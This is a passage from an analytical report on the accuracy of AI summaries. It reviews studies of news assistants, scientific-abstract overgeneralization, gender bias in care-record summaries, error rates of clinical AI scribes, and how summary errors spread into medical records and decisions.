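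Misquotations are the clearest evidence that a summary can do more than restate its source, because a quotation only has to be copied. A British union leader had said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" but still presented it as a quotation. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

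The subject also made a large difference. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst when facts were changing quickly or when the answer depended on whose opinion it gave.

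The assistants seemed to be improving. Among answers to the BBC alone, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, while the share with a significant accuracy problem fell less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237, and the BBC used paid or business versions of some assistants in the first round. The judges also had an interest in the result, since they worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. However, the examples they published are specific enough to check, and the altered quotation is an error regardless of the judges' interest.

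The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would be useful, because the companies have since replaced the models it tested.

Search engines now place AI summaries above their lists of links, a position that implies reliability, as the BBC's article on Apple observed. The EBU tested four assistants, not these summaries, so its percentages do not apply to them directly. A search summary can fail because the search engine chose a poor page, which the model condensed faithfully, or because the model misstated a good page. A fair test would have to count these failures separately rather than combine them in a single accuracy score, since only the second kind bears on whether the model restates its sources.

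Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, according to research the BBC published alongside the EBU's report.

### Scientific findings that grow in the summary

Research papers are a cleaner test of whether a summary only restates its source, because the model receives the whole text and doesn't need to look anything up. Their findings also depend heavily on small qualifications. For example, a 26-week trial of teenagers on one dose of a drug supports a claim about those teenagers, at that dose, over those 26 weeks.

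Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts (the short summaries that scientists put at the head of their own papers) and 100 full medical articles, all from leading journals. The researchers looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader than the original:

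- A quantified or limited claim becomes a general one. "Among adults with obesity, surgery was associated with less cancer" turns into "surgery is associated with less cancer".
- The past tense becomes the present, so that a result about the people in the study reads as a fact about people now.
- A description becomes a recommendation. "The patients benefited" turns into "doctors should offer this treatment".

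Two of the researchers marked every text as broad or restricted. A third checked 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and agreement was high. The researchers then compared how often the originals and the summaries contained a broad conclusion. The figures below are for the 100 medical abstracts, the only ones that all ten models summarized. The researchers also asked some models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

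| Text | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
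| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of a broad conclusion are 20/80, or 0.25, for the original abstracts and 65/35, or about 1.9, for ChatGPT-4o's summaries. The odds ratio is therefore a little over seven, although 65% is only about three times 20%. After adjusting for the wording of the request and the model's settings, the researchers put the odds ratio at 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3. The odds ratio for all the models together was 2.

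One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original reported that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. Its summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention. A doctor in a hurry might prescribe the drug based on that sentence.

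Some broadened claims are less serious. The study also counts a summary as too broad if it says that coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats where the abstract said that it "did not". Many readers would accept the present tense as ordinary English, and the researchers acknowledge that broad statements are sometimes justified. They checked only whether each summary claimed more than the original, not whether the evidence supported the broader claim. The percentages therefore measure changes of scope and overstate the share of summaries that would mislead anyone.

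The comparison with human writers partly answers this objection, because the same rules applied to both. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes specialists' short summaries of medical papers. Its summaries of the 100 full articles did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. For summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the specialists' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). These specialists write for other doctors, though, and a university press office under pressure to publicize its research might have done much worse.

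Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the study, and DeepSeek went from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Nobody knows why the instruction had this effect, but a deployer who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may make the problem worse. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, reduced the problem. The odds were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, but most chatbot users cannot change that setting.

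Newer models generally did worse. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 broadened conclusions far more often than their predecessors. The researchers suspect this is because companies train models on the preferences of human raters, who like confident and widely applicable answers. But ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent model tested, did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The last tests date from March 2025, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 behave.

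None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. That finding is easy to overstate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 40%, narrowly missed statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5, at 41%, narrowly reached it. Claude 2 comes closest to what the first premise describes, since it drew almost exactly as many broad conclusions as the scientists had.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

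A summary of a care record has more direct consequences. English councils base the amount of help they give an older person on need, and whoever decides may know the case mainly from the file.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether a model would summarize the same needs in the same way for a man and a woman. He took real descriptions of older people's needs, which social workers at a London council had written between 2010 and 2020, and made a second version of each, changing only the gender. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". He left out records where the change would make no sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and kept 617 matched pairs.

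The standard he applied is called counterfactual fairness. Let A be the person's gender, X everything else in the record and Ŷ the model's output. The model is fair to a person with gender a if, for the other gender a′ and every possible output y,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | A = a, X = x).

Changing only the gender should not make any possible summary more or less likely. Since two summaries are rarely identical even when the gender stays the same, Rickman compared them in bulk. He counted words on particular themes and used other software to score how positive or negative each sentence was.

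Four models wrote a total of 29,616 summaries at six maximum lengths. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and two older models, BART and T5, served as benchmarks.

Gemma used more health terms in its summaries of men than in those of women. The male versions contained 15,065 terms for physical health and 3,623 for mental health, compared with 14,391 and 3,351 in the female versions. Those gaps are about 5% and 8%. For physical health, the average summary had roughly 4.1 terms for a man and 3.9 for a woman, a difference no reader would notice.

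The differences were larger for particular words. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Its summaries of women more often began by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") rather than the person.

In one matched pair, the man had gone into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", according to his summary. The summary for a woman with an identical case mentioned only the fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's summary included a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's referred only to her "current situation" and her healthcare needs. A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man in both cases.

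Hardly any of this came from fabrication. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, where a term appeared in a summary but not in the matching record. Gemma's summaries of women were mostly true, but they left out diagnoses or replaced them with vaguer words, as the Northfield summary left out the untested homes. A check for invented diagnoses would have missed these changes.

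Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any of Rickman's measures. Its counts for physical health were 13,618 for men and 13,696 for women. Llama 3 had also written the gender-swapped records, which might raise doubts about the comparison, but Rickman kept only pairs that matched sentence by sentence in word count. The older models sometimes described men and women differently, though not always in the same direction. BART, for example, used "disabled" only for women.

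The bias therefore comes from particular models and is not inevitable in summarizing. But a model that does well on one kind of source may do worse on another. Rickman cites other researchers who found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia material.

The study has limits as a guide to choosing a product. Both 2024 models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and no record was longer than 500 words, whereas a real care file can cover decades. Rickman did not test newer models or examine how the summaries affected decisions, so he has not shown that any woman received less care. He considers it optimistic to expect an in-person assessment to cancel the first impression entirely.

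LSE's announcement of the research, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), says that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models. A council that does not know which model its supplier uses cannot tell whether it has bought something like Gemma or like Llama 3.

### Where a summary can come close to restating

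The premise that a summary only restates its source is partly right. Claude 2 kept to the scope of medical abstracts about as well as their authors had, and specialists at *Journal Watch* kept to the scope of whole articles. Llama 3 treated men and women alike when it summarized short care records. Nothing in these studies suggests that a model must distort what it shortens, though how often clinical notes are faithful is a separate question with its own evidence.

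A summary is most likely to restate its source when the source is short, deals with settled facts and contains little the reader might need that won't fit in the summary. The minutes of a brief meeting can list every decision, with the person responsible and the date. A notice of roadworks can lose half its words and still include which road is closed and when. In such cases the summarizer has few choices to make, and a reader who knows the subject can quickly see whether anything is missing.

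A summary is less likely to only restate its source the shorter it is relative to what matters in the source. Even a very good model cannot fit five unrelated headlines into one line without losing or distorting something. In some sources, much of the meaning depends on short words or phrases that look dispensable, such as "possibly" in a diagnosis, "alleged" in a court report, or "among adults with obesity" in a trial. Removing them makes the text easier to read but changes what it claims. Other sources serve several readers. A hospital record matters to the surgeon, the pharmacist and the person arranging care at home, and no single paragraph will contain what each of them needs.

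Older extractive programs copied sentences word for word, which prevents only some of these errors. Copying keeps "warrant" in the headline and the 26 weeks in the trial result if the program picks the right sentence. It would not have fixed the Northfield summary, because a program could have assembled that summary almost entirely from the article's own words.

A fixed template leaves the model less choice about what to include. If the form for summarizing a water report has a line for homes not yet tested, the model has to fill it in or leave a visible gap. But the line is there only because someone who knew about water decided beforehand that untested homes matter.

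## How often clinical summaries are wrong

The second premise of the low-stakes argument is that errors are rare. Whether that is true depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. A product's provider can truthfully report errors in 1.5% of sentences, while a hospital using the same product finds errors in about a third of its notes.

### Sentences, notes and patients

Suppose that 1.5% of the sentences an AI scribe writes contain a fabrication, and that a typical note has 30 sentences. If each sentence had the same chance of being wrong whatever happened in the others, the chance of at least one fabrication in a note would be

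1 − (1 − 0.015)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The calculation wrongly treats errors as independent. A muffled recording can spoil many sentences in the same note. If the software mistranscribes a drug's name, the wrong drug may appear in the history, the medication list and the plan. The model also generates each word based on the words before it, so an invented examination finding can lead to an invented diagnosis. Errors therefore cluster in some notes, so the share of notes with errors is lower than the formula gives.

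In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check 40 reference notes that researchers use as model answers when they test AI scribes. Gupta and colleagues work for Suki AI, which sells an AI scribe. Only 5.4% of the 1,878 sentences contained something the conversation did not support, but 32 of the 40 notes (80%) had at least one such sentence. With about 47 sentences per note, the figure would have been 93% if the errors had been independent.

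Counting by patient raises the figure again. If one note in twenty contained a serious error, a patient with ten notes a year would have about a 40% chance of at least one such error that year, still assuming that errors are independent. The chance would be higher for patients whose accents the software handles badly and lower for most others.

### What doctors found in AI drafts

The largest sentence-by-sentence count of errors comes from another company, Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of mock consultations. Most of the experiments tested a different way of instructing GPT-4 to write the note. Everyone on the team worked for Tortus, although the paper declares no competing interests. Fifty doctors, paid £5 a note, checked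 the notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript. Of these, 56 were distortions that denied something true, rather than strict fabrications. The reviewers rated 84 of the 191 as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 1,712 sentences that the doctors thought clinically relevant (3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts), and 286 of those omissions were major.

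The doctors found an average of 0.42 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions per note, so omissions were nine times as common. The two percentages make omissions look only a little more than twice as common because the one for unsupported statements is a share of the note, while the one for omissions is a share of the much longer transcript. Unsupported sentences were more likely to be major than omissions, but major omissions still outnumbered major unsupported sentences by more than three to one.

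Error rates also varied widely between setups, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 made one major unsupported statement in 25 notes with one prompt, but 25 such statements with another that had it list the facts before writing. Asgari and colleagues say their best results beat published rates for human note-takers, but they refined the prompts on the same small set of mock consultations, so the results would probably be worse on new ones.

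Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. At the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteer physicians piloted an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts themselves, usually on the same day. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 18% of the rated drafts omitted something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained a fabrication, and 9.3% included something from the conversation that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the rated drafts.

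They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that scored 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. If 5.3% held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained an error of this kind. The figure may be too low, because physicians judged drafts of their own consultations from memory and would not have noticed a missing detail they had also forgotten. It may also be unrepresentative, because these physicians were enthusiastic about the technology and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts they were asked to rate.

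The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. These figures don't measure how often the scribe was wrong, because a doctor may rewrite a correct paragraph for style, and removing a false diagnosis may take one word. An unchanged note doesn't prove that the physician was careless, since about two thirds of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them.

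These errors also occur when the model works from a written record instead of transcribed speech. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues gave GPT-4 the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco and asked for a discharge summary of each. Two emergency doctors compared every summary with its note and found only 33% free of errors. They found an omission in 47%, a fabrication in 42%, and a statement that contradicted the note in 10%.

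Most of these errors were minor. One senior doctor rated their potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57, with only three scoring 4 or more. Some of the fabrications were standard advice to come back if symptoms got worse, which a doctor might well have added. Of the 48 fabrications, 15 arose because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and the model filled the gaps with made-up details. These included the worst error in the study, in which the patient had a migraine but GPT-4 filled a redacted passage by writing that the patient had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke.

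Live records don't contain redactions, so the part of the 42% due to redactions would not apply to them directly. But recordings have gaps where words are inaudible, and a later audit found that scribes filled those by guessing too.

The most reassuring results come from Stanford, where researchers built a tool for summarizing hospital stays and tried it for ten weeks in 2025 on a 24-bed unit. Every night, the tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary for each patient from the doctors' notes, then cross-checked the draft and added citations to the record. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the 11 doctors on the unit used its text for 57% of 384 discharges. In feedback on 100 drafts, they noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm even if left unedited.

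Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a draft that one doctor rated as likely to cause moderate harm. The draft correctly recorded that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the course of treatment was already complete and that the tablets were a precaution against something else. Two independent reviewers decided that the omission posed no risk. The other omissions mostly concerned stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis.

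The doctors found no draft likely to cause severe harm, but with a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Most of the drafts they rated were ones they had chosen to use, and those were presumably better than the rest. The results also describe a tool that Stanford switched off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from its records supplier.

By doctors' ratings, the share of drafts with a potentially serious error was about 5% at Davis, at most 3% in San Francisco and perhaps 1% at Stanford. The three groups used different scales and summarized different kinds of source, so the order of the hospitals means little. Improvements in the models may explain part of the gap. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues divided five simulated ward rounds into separate clinical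 facts and counted how many reached the note correctly. The share was 69% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five cases are very few, and both models are now old, but a rate measured on GPT-4 should not be quoted as the rate for a scribe sold today.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, the most detailed recent audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. They used 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated American consultations, and 40 scenarios they had written themselves. The scribes, which they call A, B and C, produced 565 notes.

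Fox and colleagues used AI models to look for errors in two stages. First, a model read every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each possible error with the full transcript and note. The researchers told both models to reject an error if they could defensibly do so, and a third model decided when the two disagreed.

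The panel upheld 618 findings, about one in ten. Several findings often described the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate roughly 265 distinct errors. At least one error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The errors were strongly clustered, with none in more than half the notes and 18 findings in one note.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another note, the scribe recorded the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain as nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned.

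In the second largest group, scribes invented a patient's name or sex. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Two of the scribes also included made-up physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls, including one call in which the doctor had said aloud that an examination was impossible. Scribe A often left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient.

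One error did not fit any published category. A doctor proposed a thumb spica (a splint that holds the thumb still) and immediately changed to a wrist brace, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". Two AI scribes recorded the spica as fitted. They recognized the words correctly but did not account for the doctor's correction.

The 31.3% figure is a limited guide to what happens in clinics. None of the notes came from live care, where consultations are longer and messier. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which in many hospitals would have supplied the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. But notes from the scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves had fewer errors than the rest, and excluding those notes would raise the rate to about 37%.

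The use of AI reviewers is a more serious concern, which Fox and colleagues tested on a small scale. Fox, a physician, judged a sample of possible errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld, and agreed with 20 of the 21 upheld errors. A clinician from outside the study agreed with all 12 upheld errors in a separate sample. But both samples also included possible errors that the panel had rejected, 13 in total, and the clinicians judged all of them to be genuine. The samples are too small to tell whether the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

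Fox and his co-authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. A finding that scribes need careful evaluation suits their business, although they did not test a product of their own. They have published their prompts and the evidence for each finding, so other people can repeat the method. But nobody can check the figures for individual scribes, because the company has not named the products or released the scribes' notes.

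### How the standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their results depended on how strictly they judged errors. They compared four ways of judging the same 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes, using the same transcripts each time. In the lenient version, they told Claude Opus 5 to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

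| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject where defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes with an error therefore ranges from 28% to 97%, depending on who reviews them and what instructions the reviewer is given. Neither figure is the true rate, because the 28% excludes real mistakes that someone could excuse as a matter of convention, and the 97% includes many that would never affect a patient. A figure such as "one note in three" is incomplete without the standard used to count errors.

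People's standards vary as well. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, clinicians first marked 44 sentences in the 40 reference notes as unsupported. The total rose to 102 after a second look at every sentence on which the clinicians and an AI judge disagreed. The person making the final decisions could see the AI's verdicts, which may have raised the count, but the first review probably missed many unsupported sentences.

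Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from another vendor, in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. In a third vendor's study, the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors, so a provider could honestly advertise either figure.

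The method also affects which kind of error looks most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier, human-reviewed audits, but 23% in the census by Fox and colleagues. This difference probably comes from the method rather than from scribes leaving out less. The panel upheld a quarter of the proposed fabrications but only 6% of the proposed omissions, because a reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might miss it.

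When two studies use the same unit, their results can be close. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and the Davis physicians found one in 18%. Their methods were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

These results show that the second premise is true of individual sentences but false of whole notes. Most sentences in AI drafts are correct, but a quarter to two thirds of drafts contain something that a careful reviewer would call an error, and nearly all do under a broader definition of error. Errors that could seriously harm a patient are much less common, appearing in a few per cent of drafts. That is still a large number in a hospital that produces thousands of notes a week, and the premise doesn't help identify which drafts contain them.

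### Notes written by people

AI error rates are hard to interpret without human error rates for comparison, and patients who read their own records often find mistakes. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (2020), Bell and colleagues surveyed patients of three American health organisations. About one in five of those who had read their notes reported a mistake, and about four in ten of these considered it serious. Patients can misjudge what counts as an error, but they also know things about themselves that a reviewer could not check against a transcript.

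The best direct comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), in which 22 physicians in San Francisco reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They liked the two kinds about equally. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete, and averaged 2.91 errors each, against 1.82 for the doctors' summaries. A typical AI error was no more dangerous than a typical human one, but because the AI summaries had more errors, they scored higher for potential harm overall. Both scores were low, at 0.84 out of 7 for the AI summaries and 0.36 for the doctors'.

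A study for the US Veterans Health Administration was less favourable to AI. HealthDay (2026) reports that 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 people, all based on the same five staged consultations. The AI notes scored lower, in one case by 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that they did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician describes two with accented speech, one with background noise and one in which the doctor and patient wore masks. The people worked from the same recordings but had no other patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than the ones they usually write.

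Other comparisons favour AI or give mixed results. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of other physicians' text, although the AI summaries contained more fabrications. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports average scores of 37.06 out of 40 for AI notes and 34.6 for clinicians' notes, based on only 18 pairs. The AI notes scored higher for organisation and thoroughness but slightly lower for accuracy.

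Other studies show the same split between polish and accuracy. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI notes scored 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and physicians' notes scored 4.90. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, written by people with ties to the scribe's vendor, compared notes from 97 visits. Raters reported fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. It seems unlikely that physicians invent something in a fifth of their notes, so the raters were probably also counting some reasonable inferences. That would inflate both figures, but it would not obviously explain the difference between them. Asgari and colleagues found the reverse in a small comparison, with slightly more unsupported statements and fewer omissions in the clinicians' notes.

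An unedited AI draft probably has somewhat more errors but better organisation than a note by an attentive doctor. Most of these studies tested uncorrected drafts, but deployers need to know about the note that ends up in the record. That note could be better than the one it replaces if doctors catch most of the additional errors, but it will be tidier and contain more mistakes if they catch few.

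The error rates in doctors' own notes weaken one argument against AI scribes, since a hospital that rejected every tool with errors in a third of its notes might find that its doctors do no better. But these rates don't show that the errors are low-stakes, because hospitals take a doctor's mistake about an allergy seriously however common such mistakes are.

### Why few incident reports prove little

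A lack of complaints is weak evidence that AI clinical summaries are accurate, because an error is reported only if someone notices it, connects it with the AI summary rather than with the doctor who signed the note, thinks it worth reporting, and knows where to send the report. Deployers sometimes overlook this and assume that if a third of notes contained errors, somebody would have reported the harm by now.

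Suppose again that a health service files ten million notes a year and 10,000 of them contain consequential errors. If people notice the errors in one in five of those notes, they find 2,000. If they trace half of those to the scribe, or 1,000, and report one in fifty, the regulator receives 20 reports. Dividing 20 by ten million would give an error rate of one in 500,000 notes, when the true rate is one in 1,000.

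Omissions are the most common kind of error and the hardest to notice. If a summary wrongly says that a patient has diabetes, her doctor may remember that she doesn't, but nothing on the page prompts the doctor to ask about a symptom that the scribe left out. If the patient later becomes seriously ill, the record will make it look as if she never mentioned the symptom.

Errors that doctors correct don't usually produce reports either, because the doctor fixes the draft and moves on. The potentially serious errors in 19 of the Davis drafts are known because the hospital had asked physicians to fill in a form, which took them a median of 38 seconds. Without the form, the only record of those errors would have been a few changed words in the vendor's editing statistics.

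Reports to the MHRA are a particularly poor measure of harm from AI scribes, because the duty to report harm covers medical devices, and a scribe that only summarizes does not count as one. A low count could therefore mean either that scribes do little harm or that harm goes unreported because nobody has to report it.

The absence of reports is some evidence that AI scribes don't regularly cause sudden, obvious disasters, such as fatal overdoses on the day of the appointment, because doctors would probably have noticed and some cases would have become public. It is much weaker evidence that they don't cause delayed diagnoses or wrong entries that nobody reads for three years. To estimate how often those occur, a hospital has to compare a random sample of all its notes with the recordings.

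## How summary errors enter records and decisions

The third premise of the low-stakes argument, that an error stays in the summary because a summary does not make decisions, is only half true. An AI scribe does not prescribe drugs, and the software that condenses an asylum interview does not refuse the claim. But an error spreads beyond the summary as soon as somebody relies on it, and organisations produce most summaries for people to rely on.

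### How an error travels

Suppose a patient tells her GP that she once came out in a rash while taking penicillin, though she had a virus at the time. "Possible drug reaction" would be a fair summary. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns of clinical summaries that turn this phrase into "drug allergy" and so make a tentative observation into an established condition. If an AI scribe does that here, the mistake can reach a decision in five steps:

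1. *Someone files it.* The GP overlooks the change and approves the note.
2. *Someone reads it without the source.* A hospital doctor opens the record a year later. Nobody kept the recording, and nothing in the note suggests any doubt.
3. *Someone copies or codes it.* The doctor enters penicillin in the hospital's allergy field, which has no room for the story about the virus.
4. *A later summary repeats it as history.* A program drafts a letter from the hospital record and lists a "known penicillin allergy". Several documents now agree, although they all repeat one mistake.
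5. *A decision rests on it.* The patient develops a serious infection, and a doctor gives her a second-choice antibiotic.

The hospital doctor could also act on the GP's note without the copying or the second summary, but those two steps give the error more readers and hide where it came from.

The number of readers makes a large difference. Suppose the GP overlooks half of such errors, and each person who later relies on the entry has a 2% chance of making a worse decision because of it. With one later reader, the chance that the error affects a decision is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%. With fifty readers it is

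0.5 × (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) ≈ 0.32.

These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the chance that someone corrects the error. Any of the fifty readers might ask the patient about her allergy, hear about the virus and fix the entry. Whether more readers make an error safer or more dangerous therefore depends on whether they question the entry or repeat it.

### Discharge summaries written without AI

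Errors in hospital discharge summaries can harm patients, even though people regard these documents as paperwork. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) found patients coming to harm because of faulty summaries written by hospital staff. The MHRA has since classed software as an administrative tool if it drafts the summaries for a clinician to check.

HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, published in July 2025, describes a patient who had a bile-duct procedure in hospital. Pancreatitis, or inflammation of the pancreas, is a known complication. A doctor had drafted the discharge summary before the procedure and clicked "completed" instead of "save", and nobody updated it. After going home, the patient saw a GP about continuing pain. The GP did not know about the procedure, and the patient died of pancreatitis. The summary may have been accurate when the doctor wrote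 it, but it did not mention the procedure, which would have explained the pain.

Other cases involved insulin. One hospital changed a patient's insulin but produced no discharge summary. A community nurse, unaware of the change, gave the patient insulin, and the patient became unresponsive and had to be readmitted. In another case, the first referral letter and the discharge summary did not mention insulin. The community service received two further letters asking its nurses to give insulin but did not process them. Four days after discharge, the patient was back in hospital with a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

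Sending a correction may not undo an error, as the unprocessed letters show. GP practices and community services receive so many blank, duplicate and updated letters that staff often assume a second version is a copy of the first. A few experienced hospital staff told HSSIB that they telephoned when something critical had changed. A deployer that plans to fix bad AI summaries by issuing new ones would face the same problem.

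Hospital staff's assumptions about which patients were low-risk also affected what they wrote. In January 2025, 84% of the 301,412 discharges from English acute hospitals were "simple", meaning that the patient went home with little or no new care. Community nurses told HSSIB that they got poorer letters about these patients, and thought hospital staff might assume that nobody needed the information. But several of the incidents followed short stays in which doctors had changed a long-term medicine, and the nurse who had to give the next injection arrived at the patient's home not knowing the new dose.

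HSSIB collected these cases from incident reports, interviews and visits, so they show how harm happens but not how often. It found that the risks had become "normalised". Hospitals said they often heard nothing about problems with their summaries, while GPs said they lacked time to chase missing information or had seen nothing change after complaining. One hospital had failed to send some summaries for about a year before a GP's call prompted it to check. In a later comment on medicines after discharge, HSSIB said improving this flow of information was "not just an administrative task".

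However, GP practices do not act on every instruction in a discharge summary. In *Processing of discharge summaries in general practice*, a GP reviewed the records of patients aged 75 or over who had been admitted to hospital as emergencies. In 112 of 246 summaries (46%), the practice had failed to carry out something the hospital asked for, not counting cases where a GP had recorded a decision to do something else. Practices would also miss some of the mistaken instructions in an AI summary this way, but only as easily as they miss correct ones.

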